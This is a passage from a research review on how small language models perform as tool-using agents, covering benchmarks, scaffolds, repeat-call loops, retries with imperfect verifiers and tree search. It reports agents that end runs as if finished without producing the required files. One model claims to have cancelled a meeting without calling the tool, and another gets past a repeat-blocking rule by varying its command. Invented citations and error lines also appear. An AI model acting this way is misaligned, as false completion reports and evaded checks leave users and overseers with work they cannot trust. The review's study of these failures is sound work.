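Within the Qwen3 family, the overall score rose slowly with size, from 29% at 0.6 billion parameters to 41% at 8 billion and 48% at 32 billion. Moving to a newer generation made more difference than size. Qwen3.5 2B is only slightly larger than Qwen3 1.7B, but it scored 80% instead of 40% on chains of two calls, and 40% instead of 9% on branching. On branching, it also did slightly better than Qwen3 32B, which has 16 times as many parameters and scored 36%.

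Results for other models are just as inconsistent. Ministral 3 14B scored 19% overall, while the 8-billion-parameter version scored 55%. Mistral Small 3.2, with 24 billion parameters, got 93% of single calls right but only 16% of two-call chains. Karmakar and Chatterjee suspect that its tool-call format did not suit the software, because a model so reliable at single calls should complete more two-call chains.

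Only FunctionGemma, with 270 million parameters, scored zero on every tier. The next smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B, got 44% of single tool calls right, so any minimum size for making a tool call may be below 600 million parameters. FunctionGemma's failure isn't enough to locate that minimum, especially since the model also scored zero on plain instructions, which might reflect its specialised training or a mismatch with the test.

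### Never starting and giving up midway

On the planning tier, GPT-5 gave up early in 39% of its runs, sometimes after completing part of the task. In another 24%, it wrote a plan but never acted on it. It ran out of steps in only 8%, and it never called a tool that did not exist.

Gemma 4 26B failed in other ways. It ran out of steps in 41% of its runs, called tools that didn't exist in 36% and gave up early in 23%. It never stopped after only writing a plan. More steps could help an agent that is still making progress, but Karmakar and Chatterjee expect they would mostly give Gemma more chances to invent tools.

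The difference matters for a competence floor because a model that never starts has not shown that it can't do the steps. On the purchasing task, for example, Ministral 3 8B made the right tool calls but then wrote its decision as ordinary text instead of calling the tool that submits it, and it failed all five runs. When Karmakar and Chatterjee told it that it must call the submission tool, it succeeded in all five, and did so with two versions of the prompt. From the first five scores alone, the model would have seemed incapable of the task.

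### Fixes that worked for one model

The same instruction did not help Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3 32B, GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini. All four failed every run of the purchasing task even with it, because they made mistakes before they had anything to submit.

Doubling the number of steps allowed raised GPT-5's success rate on that task from one in nine to four in nine. It made no difference on the other nine tasks in the top two tiers, where GPT-5 never used the extra steps. Turning off written reasoning raised Qwen3 32B's score on two-call chains by 12 points but lowered the scores of the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions by 9 and 12 points.

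Karmakar and Chatterjee also tried a prompt that divided the work into planning, execution and submission. It lowered the scores of all four models they tested, although it had seemed likely to help every model that gave up too soon. Gemma lost 5 points overall and Ministral 3 8B lost 33. Ministral followed an instruction not to call tools while planning, gave its plan as a final answer and never reached the execution phase.

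AgentFloor found no change that helped models in general. This fits the earlier evidence that the best scaffold differs from model to model. It also makes a negative result from one standard prompt hard to interpret, because the prompt may be wrong for the model being tested.

### Ten steps and five tasks per tier

AgentFloor calls its top tier long-horizon planning, but the tasks need only 8 to 12 tool calls, and the purchasing task has a limit of ten steps. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Pan and colleagues that agents in commercial use typically take at most ten steps before a person must intervene, so tasks of this length may resemble much of the work companies gave agents at the time. They are still very short compared with the bug repairs in mini-SWE-agent, which allows 250 steps.

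GPT-5 solved 69% of those bugs, so it can keep working for ten steps, even though it scored 10% on AgentFloor's top tier. The scaffold may partly explain the low score. Mini-SWE-agent lets a model try again after a reply without a command, but on AgentFloor a plain-text answer seems to have ended the run. GPT-5 gave up or stopped at a plan in nearly two-thirds of its top-tier runs, and a reminder to continue might have rescued some of them. Karmakar and Chatterjee accept that giving up early may reflect the prompt rather than a hard limit on ability. No people attempted the tasks, so there is no independent check that the hardest ones are fair.

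Each tier has only five tasks, so the confidence intervals mostly reflect variation between runs and understate how much the scores might change with different tasks. GPT-5's 10% on the top tier comes from about five successful runs. Gemma failed all 125 of its runs there. If those runs were evenly divided, it failed each task 25 times, and its true success rate on any one task could still be as high as 11%.

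GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so the comparison also says little about the best models of 2026.

AgentFloor does not establish a minimum model size. A 2-billion-parameter model did better on branching than one with 32 billion, and an 8-billion-parameter model got the highest score on planning. The kind of task matters more than size. Every model that scored above zero on two-call chains did worse on branching, usually by a wide margin, and compounding errors alone are unlikely to explain the drop. Gemma 4 26B got 96% of single calls right but scored 59% on branching. At 96% per call, its success rate would fall to 59% only after 13 independent calls, more than even the planning tasks need. Choosing what to do next must be harder for the model than making a call when the need for it is already clear.

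A competence floor would separate stronger models from weaker ones, so a task that is harder for every model is not evidence of one. Gemma and Ministral 3 8B both scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on branching, and no model did well on planning. The results therefore show a steep rise in difficulty, but no floor in either model size or kind of task.

### Small models that stall before acting

Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*. They mainly study skill files, which are short documents that tell a model how to do a particular kind of job. In a side experiment, they tested three small models released in 2026 and concluded that all three were below a "capability floor".

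The agent works for a simulated bank and talks to a customer played by another language model. It has to identify the customer, work out which policies apply and make the right changes to the bank's database. A typical request might involve disputing a transaction and raising a credit limit, in the correct order. The 97 tasks need an average of 9.5 tool calls each. The agent succeeds only if it takes every required action and the final database matches the correct one exactly. The researchers put the necessary policy documents in the prompt, so the models did not have to find them.

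| Model | Tasks scored | Success | Database changes attempted per task | Tasks with the customer's identity verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM-2.5 (8.5B) | 95 | 6.3% | 0.54 | 22% |
| Granite 4.1 (8.8B) | 51 | 3.9% | 0.53 | 12% |
| Gemma 4 (11.9B) | 92 | 6.5% | 0.33 | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95 | 12.6% | 4.67 | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 96 | 28.1% | 3.50 | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95 | 37.9% | 4.32 | 84% |
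| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93 | 46.2% | 5.34 | 83% |

The small models rarely made wrong changes because they rarely made any changes at all. Gemma 4 reached the limit of 60 steps or ten minutes in 82 of its 92 runs, and in all 82 it had repeated an identical call at least five times. In one run it looked up the same customer by name 27 times and did nothing else. Granite 4.1 returned an empty reply, with neither text nor a tool call, on 49% of the tasks, so its 3.9% covers only the tasks on which it responded. LFM-2.5 sometimes called tools that did not exist.

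This explains the failures better than a low score would. It also means that a model can look safer in tests only because it is less capable. In the main experiment, Haiku 4.5 changed the database before verifying the customer's identity in 41.7% of tasks, and skill files cut this to 15.6%. A model that never gets as far as changing the database can't make this mistake, so it can look safer than Haiku.

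The success rates give weaker support for a floor. LFM-2.5 and Gemma 4 each completed six tasks, compared with 12 for Haiku, a difference that could be due to chance. Haiku's score is also uncertain, because Lim and colleagues report 25.0% elsewhere in the paper, apparently under the same conditions. DeepSeek V4 Flash likewise has two different scores, 37.9% and 52.7%. The roughly tenfold gap in attempted changes is much clearer, but six successes rule out a hard floor across the whole set of tasks.

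In the researchers' first attempt, a software fault could easily have been mistaken for a lack of ability. They ran the small models on Ollama, a program for using models on a personal computer. By default, Ollama kept only about 2,000 tokens of each prompt and silently discarded the rest. A typical prompt had about 5,500 tokens, so the models lost most of their instructions, including the descriptions of their tools. No model scored above 1%, and 79% of Gemma 4's output was malformed. With a larger context window, Gemma's malformed output disappeared and its success rate rose to 6.5%.

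Lim and colleagues conclude that open models below about 12 billion parameters are not yet viable for this kind of work "regardless of orchestration", meaning with any scaffold. But they ran the small models only in the plain baseline agent, so they did not test whether another scaffold would make them viable. Each model ran only once per task, with compressed weights.

AgentFloor also tested two other scaffolds on five larger models. One added skill files to the prompt. Across all conditions, it succeeded on 73 tasks the plain agent failed and failed 71 the plain agent solved, so it made almost no difference overall. It seemed to help when the agent had to search for the bank's policies, but not when it already had them. The other scaffold moved the model through fixed phases, such as verification and execution, and lowered success on four of the five models when they had the right documents.

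These results are a reason to doubt that more structure would make the small models succeed. Repeated calls used up nearly all of Gemma 4's runs, but appeared in at most one run of each larger model. A scaffold could refuse an identical call, or return the earlier result with an instruction to move on. The experiment did not go beyond the plain loop, so it is unknown whether Gemma would then verify the customer and make the right changes.

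## Five scaffolds on models of 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters

Lim and colleagues left open whether small models would do better in a scaffold that refuses repeated calls. Wang and Huang tested such a scaffold, called Mingbird, and four others on models with 0.75, 1.9, 3.7 and 4.7 billion parameters, which fit on a consumer graphics card with 8 GB of memory. They built Mingbird themselves and also wrote the tasks and the scoring program.

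### Runs that ended with no file

Each of the 18 tasks asks the agent for one or more named files and usually supplies material to work from. In one task, for example, the agent turns a program's logs into a daily usage report. The scoring program scores only the files, not the transcript, and gives partial credit for each check they pass. Every combination of scaffold, model and task ran once, for 360 runs in total. Technical faults made three of them unusable.

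| Scaffold | Score at 0.75B | 1.9B | 3.7B | 4.7B | Runs with none of the required files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mingbird | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 4 of 70 (6%) |
| pi | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 15 of 72 (21%) |
| goose | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.72 | 26 of 71 (37%) |
| OpenCode | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 32 of 72 (44%) |
| mini-SWE-agent | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 50 of 72 (69%) |

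In 127 of the 357 usable runs, the agent left none of the required files. Of those runs, 85 ended normally, as if the job were done, and 29 ran out of time. A user who watched only for crashes would have counted all 85 as successes. Searching the transcripts for error messages would still have missed 40 of the 85.

The scaffolds failed for different reasons. Mini-SWE-agent, which works well with strong models, requires a correctly formatted command in every reply. Repeated format errors ended 15 of its 18 runs at 0.75B, 15 at 1.9B and 16 at 4.7B. Those three models are from the Qwen3.5 family. The 3.7B model, from IBM's Granite family, never failed this way, so the problem seems to depend more on model family than on size.

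With pi, the smallest model often got stuck on a single command. Pi has no tool for listing a folder, so the model has to use the command line. The folder's path on the Windows test machine contained a space, and the model left out the quotation marks that such a path needs, which produced the error "cd: too many arguments". In one run it sent the same command 273 times, until it filled the 32,000-token context window. With Mingbird, the same model scored 0.79 on that task. Mingbird disabled the repeated call and later cut the context from about 7,000 tokens to 2,200, after which the model wrote the file.

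The comparison favours Mingbird, which was designed for small models on Windows. Mingbird tells the model which operating system it is on and provides a tool for listing folders, while the other scaffolds rely on a Unix-style command line. To check how much this mattered at 0.75B, Wang and Huang left out the tasks on which a rival had made the path error. Mingbird's lead over OpenCode barely changed. Its lead over pi fell from 0.48 to 0.37 on the seven remaining tasks, which are too few to rule out chance.

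The scores are also a weak measure of whether the work was correct. More than half of the 117 checks only test whether a file exists or contains certain words. Two reviewers read the output of 60 runs, 34 of which had perfect scores, and both judged the content wrong in eight of those 34. On a literature review, the 0.75B model got full marks in both pi and Mingbird, although it listed the 18 correct publication identifiers in pi and invented 22 of the 28 it listed in Mingbird.

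### Completion checks and repeat-blocking

Wang and Huang designed Mingbird around checks that run when the model signals that it has finished. The scaffold looks for missing or empty files, unfinished steps in the plan and failed tests, and makes the model continue if it finds any. Wang and Huang expected these checks to explain Mingbird's lead.

Switching off all six checks lowered the score by 0.080 at 0.75B and 0.117 at 1.9B, and made almost no difference for the two larger models. All four results are compatible with no effect. At 1.9B, the checks did prevent some runs from ending without a file. This happened on three of the 18 tasks with the checks off and on none with the checks on.

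An earlier paper on the scaffold (Wang and Huang, 2026, *Mingbird*) found a larger effect. In its experiment, with three runs per task, removing the checks and a reminder to update the task list lowered the score by 0.152 (95% interval 0.064 to 0.246). A similar comparison in the later study gives differences between −0.02 and 0.10, depending on the model. The checks probably help a little, but they cannot explain a lead of about half a point over pi, goose and OpenCode at 0.75B, because they run only when the model signals that it has finished, which a model stuck in a loop may never do.

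A rule against repetition did much more. If the model calls one tool eight times in a row and at least four of the calls are identical, Mingbird disables that tool for the rest of the task. Wang and Huang removed only this safeguard and reran the 18 tasks with the 0.75B model. The average score fell by 0.411, with an interval from 0.218 to 0.608. On eight tasks, the agent wrote at least one required file with the rule and none without it, and no task showed the reverse.

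Each task ran only once with the rule and once without it. Wang and Huang warn that repeating a run with a model this size changes its score by 0.37 on average, close to the effect they measured. The average over 18 tasks varies less, because changes on individual tasks go in both directions and partly cancel out. Mingbird's average score with the same model never changed by more than about 0.23 between sets of runs. The rule therefore very likely helps, although the exact size of its effect is uncertain and nobody has tested it alone on the larger models.

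In the 18 runs with the rule, the model still made 253 calls to tools that Mingbird had already disabled. The rule's benefit seems to come from blocking the failed approach until the model switches to another. A model that alternates between two tools never triggers the rule, because each switch resets the count.

AutoGPT and the ARC Evals agents got stuck in similar loops in 2023. A few lines of code to count identical calls would have interrupted at least the exact repeats, but nobody has measured how many more tasks the agents would then have finished. A counter would not have helped agents that bought the wrong product and stopped, or agents that drifted to a new topic, since their searches were new.

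### Why small models repeat a failed call

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found that small models become more likely to repeat a wrong call after seeing its error message, when they should become less likely to. The study tested six models with 0.135 to 1.7 billion parameters in a simulated office with 12 tools, and three of them also on repairs to short Python programs. Gumaan measured how likely each model was to write a particular wrong call before the attempt, and again once the context contained the call and its error message.

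Let *a* be the failed call, *C* the context before it and *e* the error message. The change in log-probability is

log P(*a* | *C*, *a*, *e*) − log P(*a* | *C*)

A positive value means the model became more likely to write the failed call. The average was positive for all six models. In the office, it was about 1.03 per token, which makes each token of the call about 2.8 times as likely. When Gumaan compared four possible calls, including the correct one, the failed call's share of the probability rose from 6% to 54%.

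To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral reply, *n*, such as "Call recorded." The change then splits into two parts:

[log P(*a* | *C*, *a*, *n*) − log P(*a* | *C*)] + [log P(*a* | *C*, *a*, *e*) − log P(*a* | *C*, *a*, *n*)]

The part in the first brackets is the effect of having the call in the context, and it accounted for 83% of the increase in the office. The rest is the effect of learning that the call failed, which should be negative but was slightly positive. On the Python repairs, the error message discouraged repetition a little, but the tendency to copy was typically about 61 times as strong. This resembles the self-conditioning in the running-sum experiment, where earlier mistakes in the context led to more mistakes. The effect also builds up, since a second identical failure raised the likelihood of the whole call by a further factor of about 28. This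 helps explain how a model can send one command hundreds of times.

Within a model family, larger models are less prone to copy a failed call. In the SmolLM2 family, the failed call's share of the probability after the error was 88% at 0.135 billion parameters, 75% at 0.36 billion and 48% at 1.7 billion. The larger models were no better at using the error message, however. The share also depends on the family, and was only 25% for a Llama model with 1.2 billion parameters. A line fitted to all six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but Gumaan rejects this as a prediction because leaving out a single model moves that point to anywhere between 20 and 79 billion.

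Gumaan then tested several remedies on 24 office tasks, using Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and a limit of six steps.

| Change to the scaffold | Tasks solved | Failed actions that exactly repeat an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 31% |
| Instruction not to repeat a failed call | 58% | 24% |
| Short description in place of the failed call | 33% | 16% |
| Failed call and error message deleted | 33% | 80% |
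| Exact repeats blocked | 42% | 8% |
| Short description and blocking together | 33% | 7% |

Deleting the failure from the context made repetition much worse. The model always chose its most likely output, so it made the same call when it was given the same context again. Random variation in the output would weaken this effect. The instruction not to repeat raised the success rate but had no clear effect on repetition, and Gumaan does not claim to know why.

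Blocking exact repeats nearly eliminated them, but the agent solved no more tasks. In one run, the model got past the block by repeating its faulty command with pieces of the error message added, so that each version was different. Another common failure was writing prose instead of a tool call, which the model did in 18% of its actions. For example, it announced that it had cancelled a meeting without calling the tool to cancel it.

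Wang and Huang probably saw a larger benefit partly because Mingbird disables the whole tool, so an agent cannot get around the rule by slightly changing a call. The two studies also used different models, and Wang and Huang's agents had at least ten minutes per task and could earn partial credit, while Gumaan's had six steps and had to complete the task. The results suggest that blocking repeats helps a small model only if it can find a different approach.

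### No clear trend with size

Wang and Huang's results cannot show whether a good scaffold helps small models more than large ones, because the trend depends on how they measure the benefit.

On the tasks with usable results for every scaffold and size, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 0.65 at 0.75B, 0.60 at 1.9B, 0.79 at 3.7B and 0.78 at 4.7B. The gap grew mainly because the best scaffold's score improved while format errors kept mini-SWE-agent's scores low at almost every size. Without mini-SWE-agent, the gap shows no clear trend.

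Mingbird's lead over its strongest rival was smaller for the larger models. It was 0.46 at 0.75B and 0.25 at 1.9B, then −0.06 and 0.07 for the two largest. This seems to show the opposite, but the strongest rival also changed from goose to pi, whose scores improved quickly with size. The tasks had also become too easy to separate the best scaffolds. At 4.7B, Mingbird and goose both got full marks on eight of the 18 tasks.

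The model family also changes at 3.7B, and the two smallest models ran with less compressed weights than the others, which further complicates the comparison. Wang and Huang conclude that a proper test would need harder tasks, no scaffold that fails at every size, and at least two model families at each size. The earlier disagreement over whether strong or weak models gain more from a scaffold therefore remains unresolved.

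### Three roles for one 8-billion-parameter model

In *Three Roles, One Model*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues (2026) tried to fix several kinds of failure at once. They ran Qwen3-8B on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to do everyday tasks in nine simulated apps. The apps offer 457 operations, many of which require the agent to log in and keep an access token.

The scaffold gives the same model three roles:

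1. As a summariser, it shortens a long history but copies access tokens and other essential details exactly.
2. As the main agent, it reads the shortened history and writes the next piece of code.
3. As a corrector, it compares that code with the documentation and revises it. It can see the latest error but not the rest of the conversation, so it is less likely to repeat earlier mistakes.

With full-precision weights and a 12,000-token context window, the scaffold raised the success rate from 5.4% (9 of 168 tasks) to 8.9% (15 tasks). With compressed weights and a 32,000-token window, the rate rose from 3.0% (5 tasks) to 5.9% (10 tasks). In both cases, the confidence intervals with and without the scaffold overlap.

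Nearly all the improvement was on the easiest tasks. At full precision, the model solved 9 of the 57 easiest tasks without the scaffold and 15 with it, but none of the 111 harder ones either way. The compressed version solved two of the harder tasks without the scaffold and two with it. On the hardest tasks, the corrector sometimes made up access tokens because it could not see the real ones, which appeared earlier in the conversation.

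The 8.9% score is slightly above the 7.1% published for DeepSeek-Coder 33B, an older model about four times the size, but the difference is only about three tasks and could easily be chance. Llama 3 70B scored 20.8% and GPT-4o 48.8%, so the scaffold closed only a small part of the gap to much stronger models.

McClendon and colleagues also cite another group's result for Qwen3-8B, an average of 15.0% over four runs without added memory. They attribute the gap between that result and their own 5.4% to the repeated runs. But averaging several runs does not raise the expected score, so something else in the set-up must matter, and it may have made more difference than the three roles did.

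McClendon and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the failures by cause. With the compressed model, failures from wrong parameters fell from 29 to 15, while planning errors rose from 43 to 54. They infer that fixing mechanical mistakes exposed the model's weakness at planning. Login and credential failures, which are also mechanical, fell only from 46 to 43, even though the summariser had instructions to preserve that information.

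### How far a scaffold lowers the floor

Mingbird made the smallest model, at 0.75B, about as useful as the 1.9B model in another scaffold. The 0.75B model averaged 0.66, 0.50 and 0.43 in three sets of runs, compared with 0.41 for the 1.9B model in pi, the best of the other scaffolds at that size. A larger model could also make up for a less suitable scaffold. Pi's score rose from 0.17 with the 0.75B model to 0.89 with the 4.7B model.

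Wang and Huang came closest to testing directly for a minimum capability when they weakened the 3.7B Granite model by compressing its weights and ran it in Mingbird and pi.

| Average bits per weight | Mingbird | pi |
|---|---|---|
| 6.50 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 4.85 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| 3.63 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| 3.15 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

At the two higher levels, pi lost mainly because it was slow, and its scores nearly matched Mingbird's when unfinished work was counted. At 3.15 bits, the model achieved almost nothing in either scaffold, although 14 of the 18 runs in Mingbird finished. This is evidence that these two scaffolds need a minimum model capability for this set of tasks, though compression may damage a model in ways that making it smaller would not.

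A score of zero in all five scaffolds is weaker evidence. The 3.7B model scored zero on the literature review in all five, yet the 0.75B model got full marks on it in Mingbird and pi. The 0.75B model scored zero on two other tasks in every scaffold. Those tasks may be beyond it, but one run in each scaffold is not enough to show that.

These scaffolds helped most with failures that ordinary software can detect, such as an identical call, a missing file or a wrong parameter name. They helped much less with bad plans and invented facts, and sometimes a scaffold made invention more likely. In one test in *Mingbird*, a 2-billion-parameter model had to find three error lines in a long log. Mingbird gave it only the last 2,500 characters, which did not include the error lines, along with instructions for saving the full output to a file and searching that instead. The model did not follow the instructions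 and made up three plausible error lines. Its average score was 0.35 when the output was shortened and 1.00 without shortening.

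## Repeated attempts, checking and forced output formats

Mingbird and similar scaffolds are designed to help a weak model complete a task in a single run. A scaffold can also start the same task many times and keep an attempt that passes a check. In 2024, a weaker model using this method fixed more real software bugs than the best stronger models did with a single attempt at each. How well this works depends on how often an attempt succeeds and how often the check accepts a failed one.

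### 250 attempts at each bug

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 GitHub issues that each need a change to only one file. They ran the model in a scaffold called Moatless Tools. Each attempt started from scratch, with no information from the others. An issue counted as solved if at least one attempt passed the tests.

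The model solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time, which combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 43%. With five attempts, the model solved more issues than either of those two models did in the same scaffold, and it cost less.

| Base model in Moatless Tools, 2024 | Attempts per issue | Issues solved | Cost for all 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
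| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |

At the same price per attempt, 250 attempts would cost $1.80 per issue.

The comparison favors repeated attempts because the same tests were used to pick the winning attempt and to score it. A developer with a new bug report has the project's existing tests but usually none for the missing fix. The 56% is therefore what the model could reach with an ideal way of choosing among its attempts. Brown and colleagues also found that the tests for 11.3% of the issues gave inconsistent results on the same code, so a wrong fix could pass by luck. Leaving those issues out made little difference.

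Better models, such as DeepSeek V4 Flash, have since made so many attempts unnecessary for most bugs of this kind.

### How attempts add up

If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. Brown and colleagues call the share of problems that at least one attempt solves "coverage", which is pass@k for the whole set.

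| Success rate per attempt (*q*) | 5 attempts | 250 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 9.6% | 99.4% | almost 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.5% | 22% | almost 100% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

While the total remains small, *k* attempts multiply the chance of success by nearly *k*, which does nothing for a rate of zero.

As on τ-bench, success rates varied greatly between tasks. If every issue had the same 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, five attempts would have solved 58% of them, but they solved only 29.6%. An issue that went unsolved in 250 attempts could still have a *q* as high as 1.2%, so further attempts would probably solve some of the remaining 44%.

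Strictly speaking, *q* is rarely zero. A model that picks its tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities, has some tiny chance of producing almost any text. Brown and colleagues point out that such a model would solve everything with unlimited attempts. A task whose answer is a piece of text may therefore have no hard floor, although a rate of one in a trillion trillion is effectively zero.

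Brown and colleagues also gave smaller models 10,000 attempts per problem. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma solved 0.02% of problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. On competition maths, the 160-million-parameter Pythia-160M rose from 0.27% to 57%. The maths result is weaker evidence of ability than the percentage suggests, because only the final answer counted and 10,000 guesses will often include the right short number. A manual check of Llama 3 8B's correct answers to easier problems found sound reasoning in more than 90% of them, but the check did not cover Pythia's answers.

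All eight Pythia models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, scored zero on CodeContests after 10,000 attempts per problem. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code. Gemma solved some of the problems with a sixth as many parameters as the largest Pythia model, which suggests that the kind of training mattered more than size for this task.

Within a model family, raising coverage from one given level to another took roughly the same multiple of attempts at every model size. To reach the same coverage as a larger model, a smaller one therefore needed more attempts by a roughly constant factor, as long as it solved any problems at all.

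### Checks that accept wrong answers

Most verifiers make mistakes. A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and the false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Suppose that a scaffold keeps trying until the verifier accepts something, and that the verifier always accepts a correct answer. On each attempt, it accepts a correct answer with probability *q* and a wrong one with probability *f*(1 − *q*). The share of accepted answers that are correct is therefore

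*q* / (*q* + *f*(1 − *q*))

This formula does not include the number of attempts, so making more attempts cannot raise the result. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024; first titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*) gives this ceiling as its main argument against using retries to match a stronger model.

| Success rate per attempt | Accepted answers that are correct, *f* = 5% | Accepted answers that are correct, *f* = 0.1% |
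|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 69% | 99% |
| 2% | 29% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 50% |

If a verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers and the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the scaffold accepts an answer after about 20 attempts on average, and 98% of the answers it accepts are wrong. For 90% of accepted answers to be correct, the verifier would have to accept only about 0.01% of wrong answers. A weaker model therefore needs a stricter verifier as well as more attempts.

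Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to decide whether accepted programs were correct. In one task, a program had to return only the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution also cut off their decimals, but the original tests missed this error because they used only whole numbers.

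Weaker models produced more of these false positives. For some, the solutions that passed the original tests were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so even unlimited retries could not raise their accuracy to GPT-4o's first-attempt level.

Retries can do harm, as they can for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. Stroebl and colleagues describe 58% of the tasks as easy for this model, with an 87% success rate, and 42% as hard, with a 13% success rate. The original tests accepted a quarter of its wrong programs. At these rates, a single attempt gives the user a correct program 56% of the time and an accepted but wrong one 11% of the time. Retrying until the tests accept a program raises those shares to 72% and 28%. If an accepted wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the user is slightly better off with a single attempt.

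False positives become more common with repeated attempts because the easy tasks are solved first. After several rejections, the task is probably a hard one, where a wrong program is more likely than a correct one to be accepted. When Stroebl and colleagues set the harm of a false positive at four times the benefit of a correct answer, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined. When the harm was high enough, it was best not to use the model at all.

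The size of the effect varied between model families, and the experiment covered only short functions with human-written tests. Better tests would raise the maximum performance, but tests written by a weak model could well be worse than the human-written ones.

### Tasks with and without a reliable check

| Task | Check before the result is used | Can the agent discard a failed attempt? |
|---|---|---|
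| Formal proof | A proof checker, which accepts only valid proofs | Yes |
| Software repair | Tests, which are cheap but miss some faults | Yes, if it works on a copy |
| Maths question without a known answer | Voting or a scoring model, both unreliable | Yes |
| Market research | A person who reads it and checks the sources | Yes |
| Email, purchase or negotiation | None that settles how the other side will respond | Often not |

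Repeated attempts work best for proofs, although a proof checker cannot verify that the formal statement expresses what the user meant. A scaffold's completion checks are much weaker, because a required file can exist but contain invented facts.

The maths results in *Large Language Monkeys* show that extra attempts can add little when the check is poor. As the number of attempts rose from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems for which Llama 3 8B produced at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the best method for choosing an answer improved only from 40.5% to 41.4%. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar gap for agents with broad tasks. Parallel attempts made it more likely that one was right, but the agents could not reliably identify it.

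Repeated attempts can do harm if each one has real effects. An agent that tries 29 times to book a flight may buy 29 tickets. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) tests a way to avoid this. The agent rehearses several complete runs against a simulator that predicts how the software would respond, and the scaffold carries out only the run with the best predicted outcome. With GPT-5.4, real success on τ-bench rose from 52% with one rehearsal to 79% with 16. On AppWorld, it rose from 52% to 65%.

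GPT-5.4 is a strong model, so these results don't show that rehearsal would turn a weak model into a working agent. The simulator also has to be accurate, and a person's response to an offer is much harder to predict than the behavior of a shop's database, which follows fixed rules.

### Tree search over an agent's actions

Restarting a task discards every correct step before the mistake. Tree search avoids this by treating each state as a point where several paths can branch.

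1. The model proposes several actions from the current state.
2. The scaffold tries or simulates each one and saves the resulting states.
3. A scorer, often another call to a language model, rates the states.
4. The scaffold continues from the most promising one, which may be an earlier state.
5. The search ends when a path succeeds or the budget runs out.

Retrying individual steps can take far fewer attempts than rerunning the whole task. An agent that gets 80% of steps right needs about 210,000 complete runs for a 95% chance of finishing a 50-step task. If the scaffold could undo every step and judge each one perfectly, allowing up to three proposals per step would give a 67% chance of finishing, and allowing up to four would give a 92% chance with at most 200 proposals in total. The agent would still fail if the task included a step the model never gets right.

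*TreeFlex* (2026) describes several ways to choose the next branch. Tree of Thoughts explores either level by level or one path at a time. Language Agent Tree Search uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs that splits the search between promising branches and less explored ones. SWE-Search applies the same method to software repair and saves each version of the code, so it can easily return to an earlier one. *BEAP-Agent* (2026), which operates a computer screen, uses a simpler rule. The agent follows one path until it has no untried actions left, then goes back to the nearest earlier screen that has some.

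Returning to an earlier point in a task is harder on a live website. According to *WebOperator* (2025), an earlier method reset the whole site and replayed every action up to the chosen point. WebOperator first tests the return in a separate browser tab, so a failed attempt does not disturb the main session. Neither method can undo actions such as sending an email.

The other difficulty is the scorer. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared search methods on 500 competition maths questions, using a PaLM 2 model from Google and a scorer, a second model trained to judge each step of a solution. Beam search, which keeps only the best-rated partial solutions after each step, did better than choosing among complete answers when compute was limited, but often did worse when more was available. Looking a few steps ahead before rating a partial solution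 should have made the ratings more accurate, but it generally gave the worst results for the same amount of compute.

Snell and colleagues found that more beam search lowered accuracy on easy questions, which they attribute to errors in the scorer. Searching harder turned up solutions that the scorer rated highly for bad reasons, including some with repetitive filler and others only one or two steps long. Beam search helped on moderately hard questions, but no method made much progress on the hardest fifth.

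### Running a small model longer

Snell and colleagues also asked whether a developer with a fixed amount of computation should train a larger model or run a smaller one for longer. Let *N* be the small model's parameters, *D*ₜ the number of training tokens and *D*ᵣ the number of tokens the model will generate in use. Training takes about 6*ND*ₜ operations and use takes about 2*ND*ᵣ. A model with *M* times as many parameters, trained on the same data, multiplies both costs by *M*. If the developer spends the same total on the small model, it can generate more tokens by a factor of

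*M* + 3(*D*ₜ/*D*ᵣ)(*M* − 1)

Snell and colleagues compared their model with one about 14 times larger. The smaller model's allowance of extra inference compute depends heavily on how much people will use the model, because training happens only once.

| Tokens generated in use, per training token | Extra running allowed for the small model |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | about 258 times |
| 0.79 | about 63 times |
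| 22 | about 16 times |

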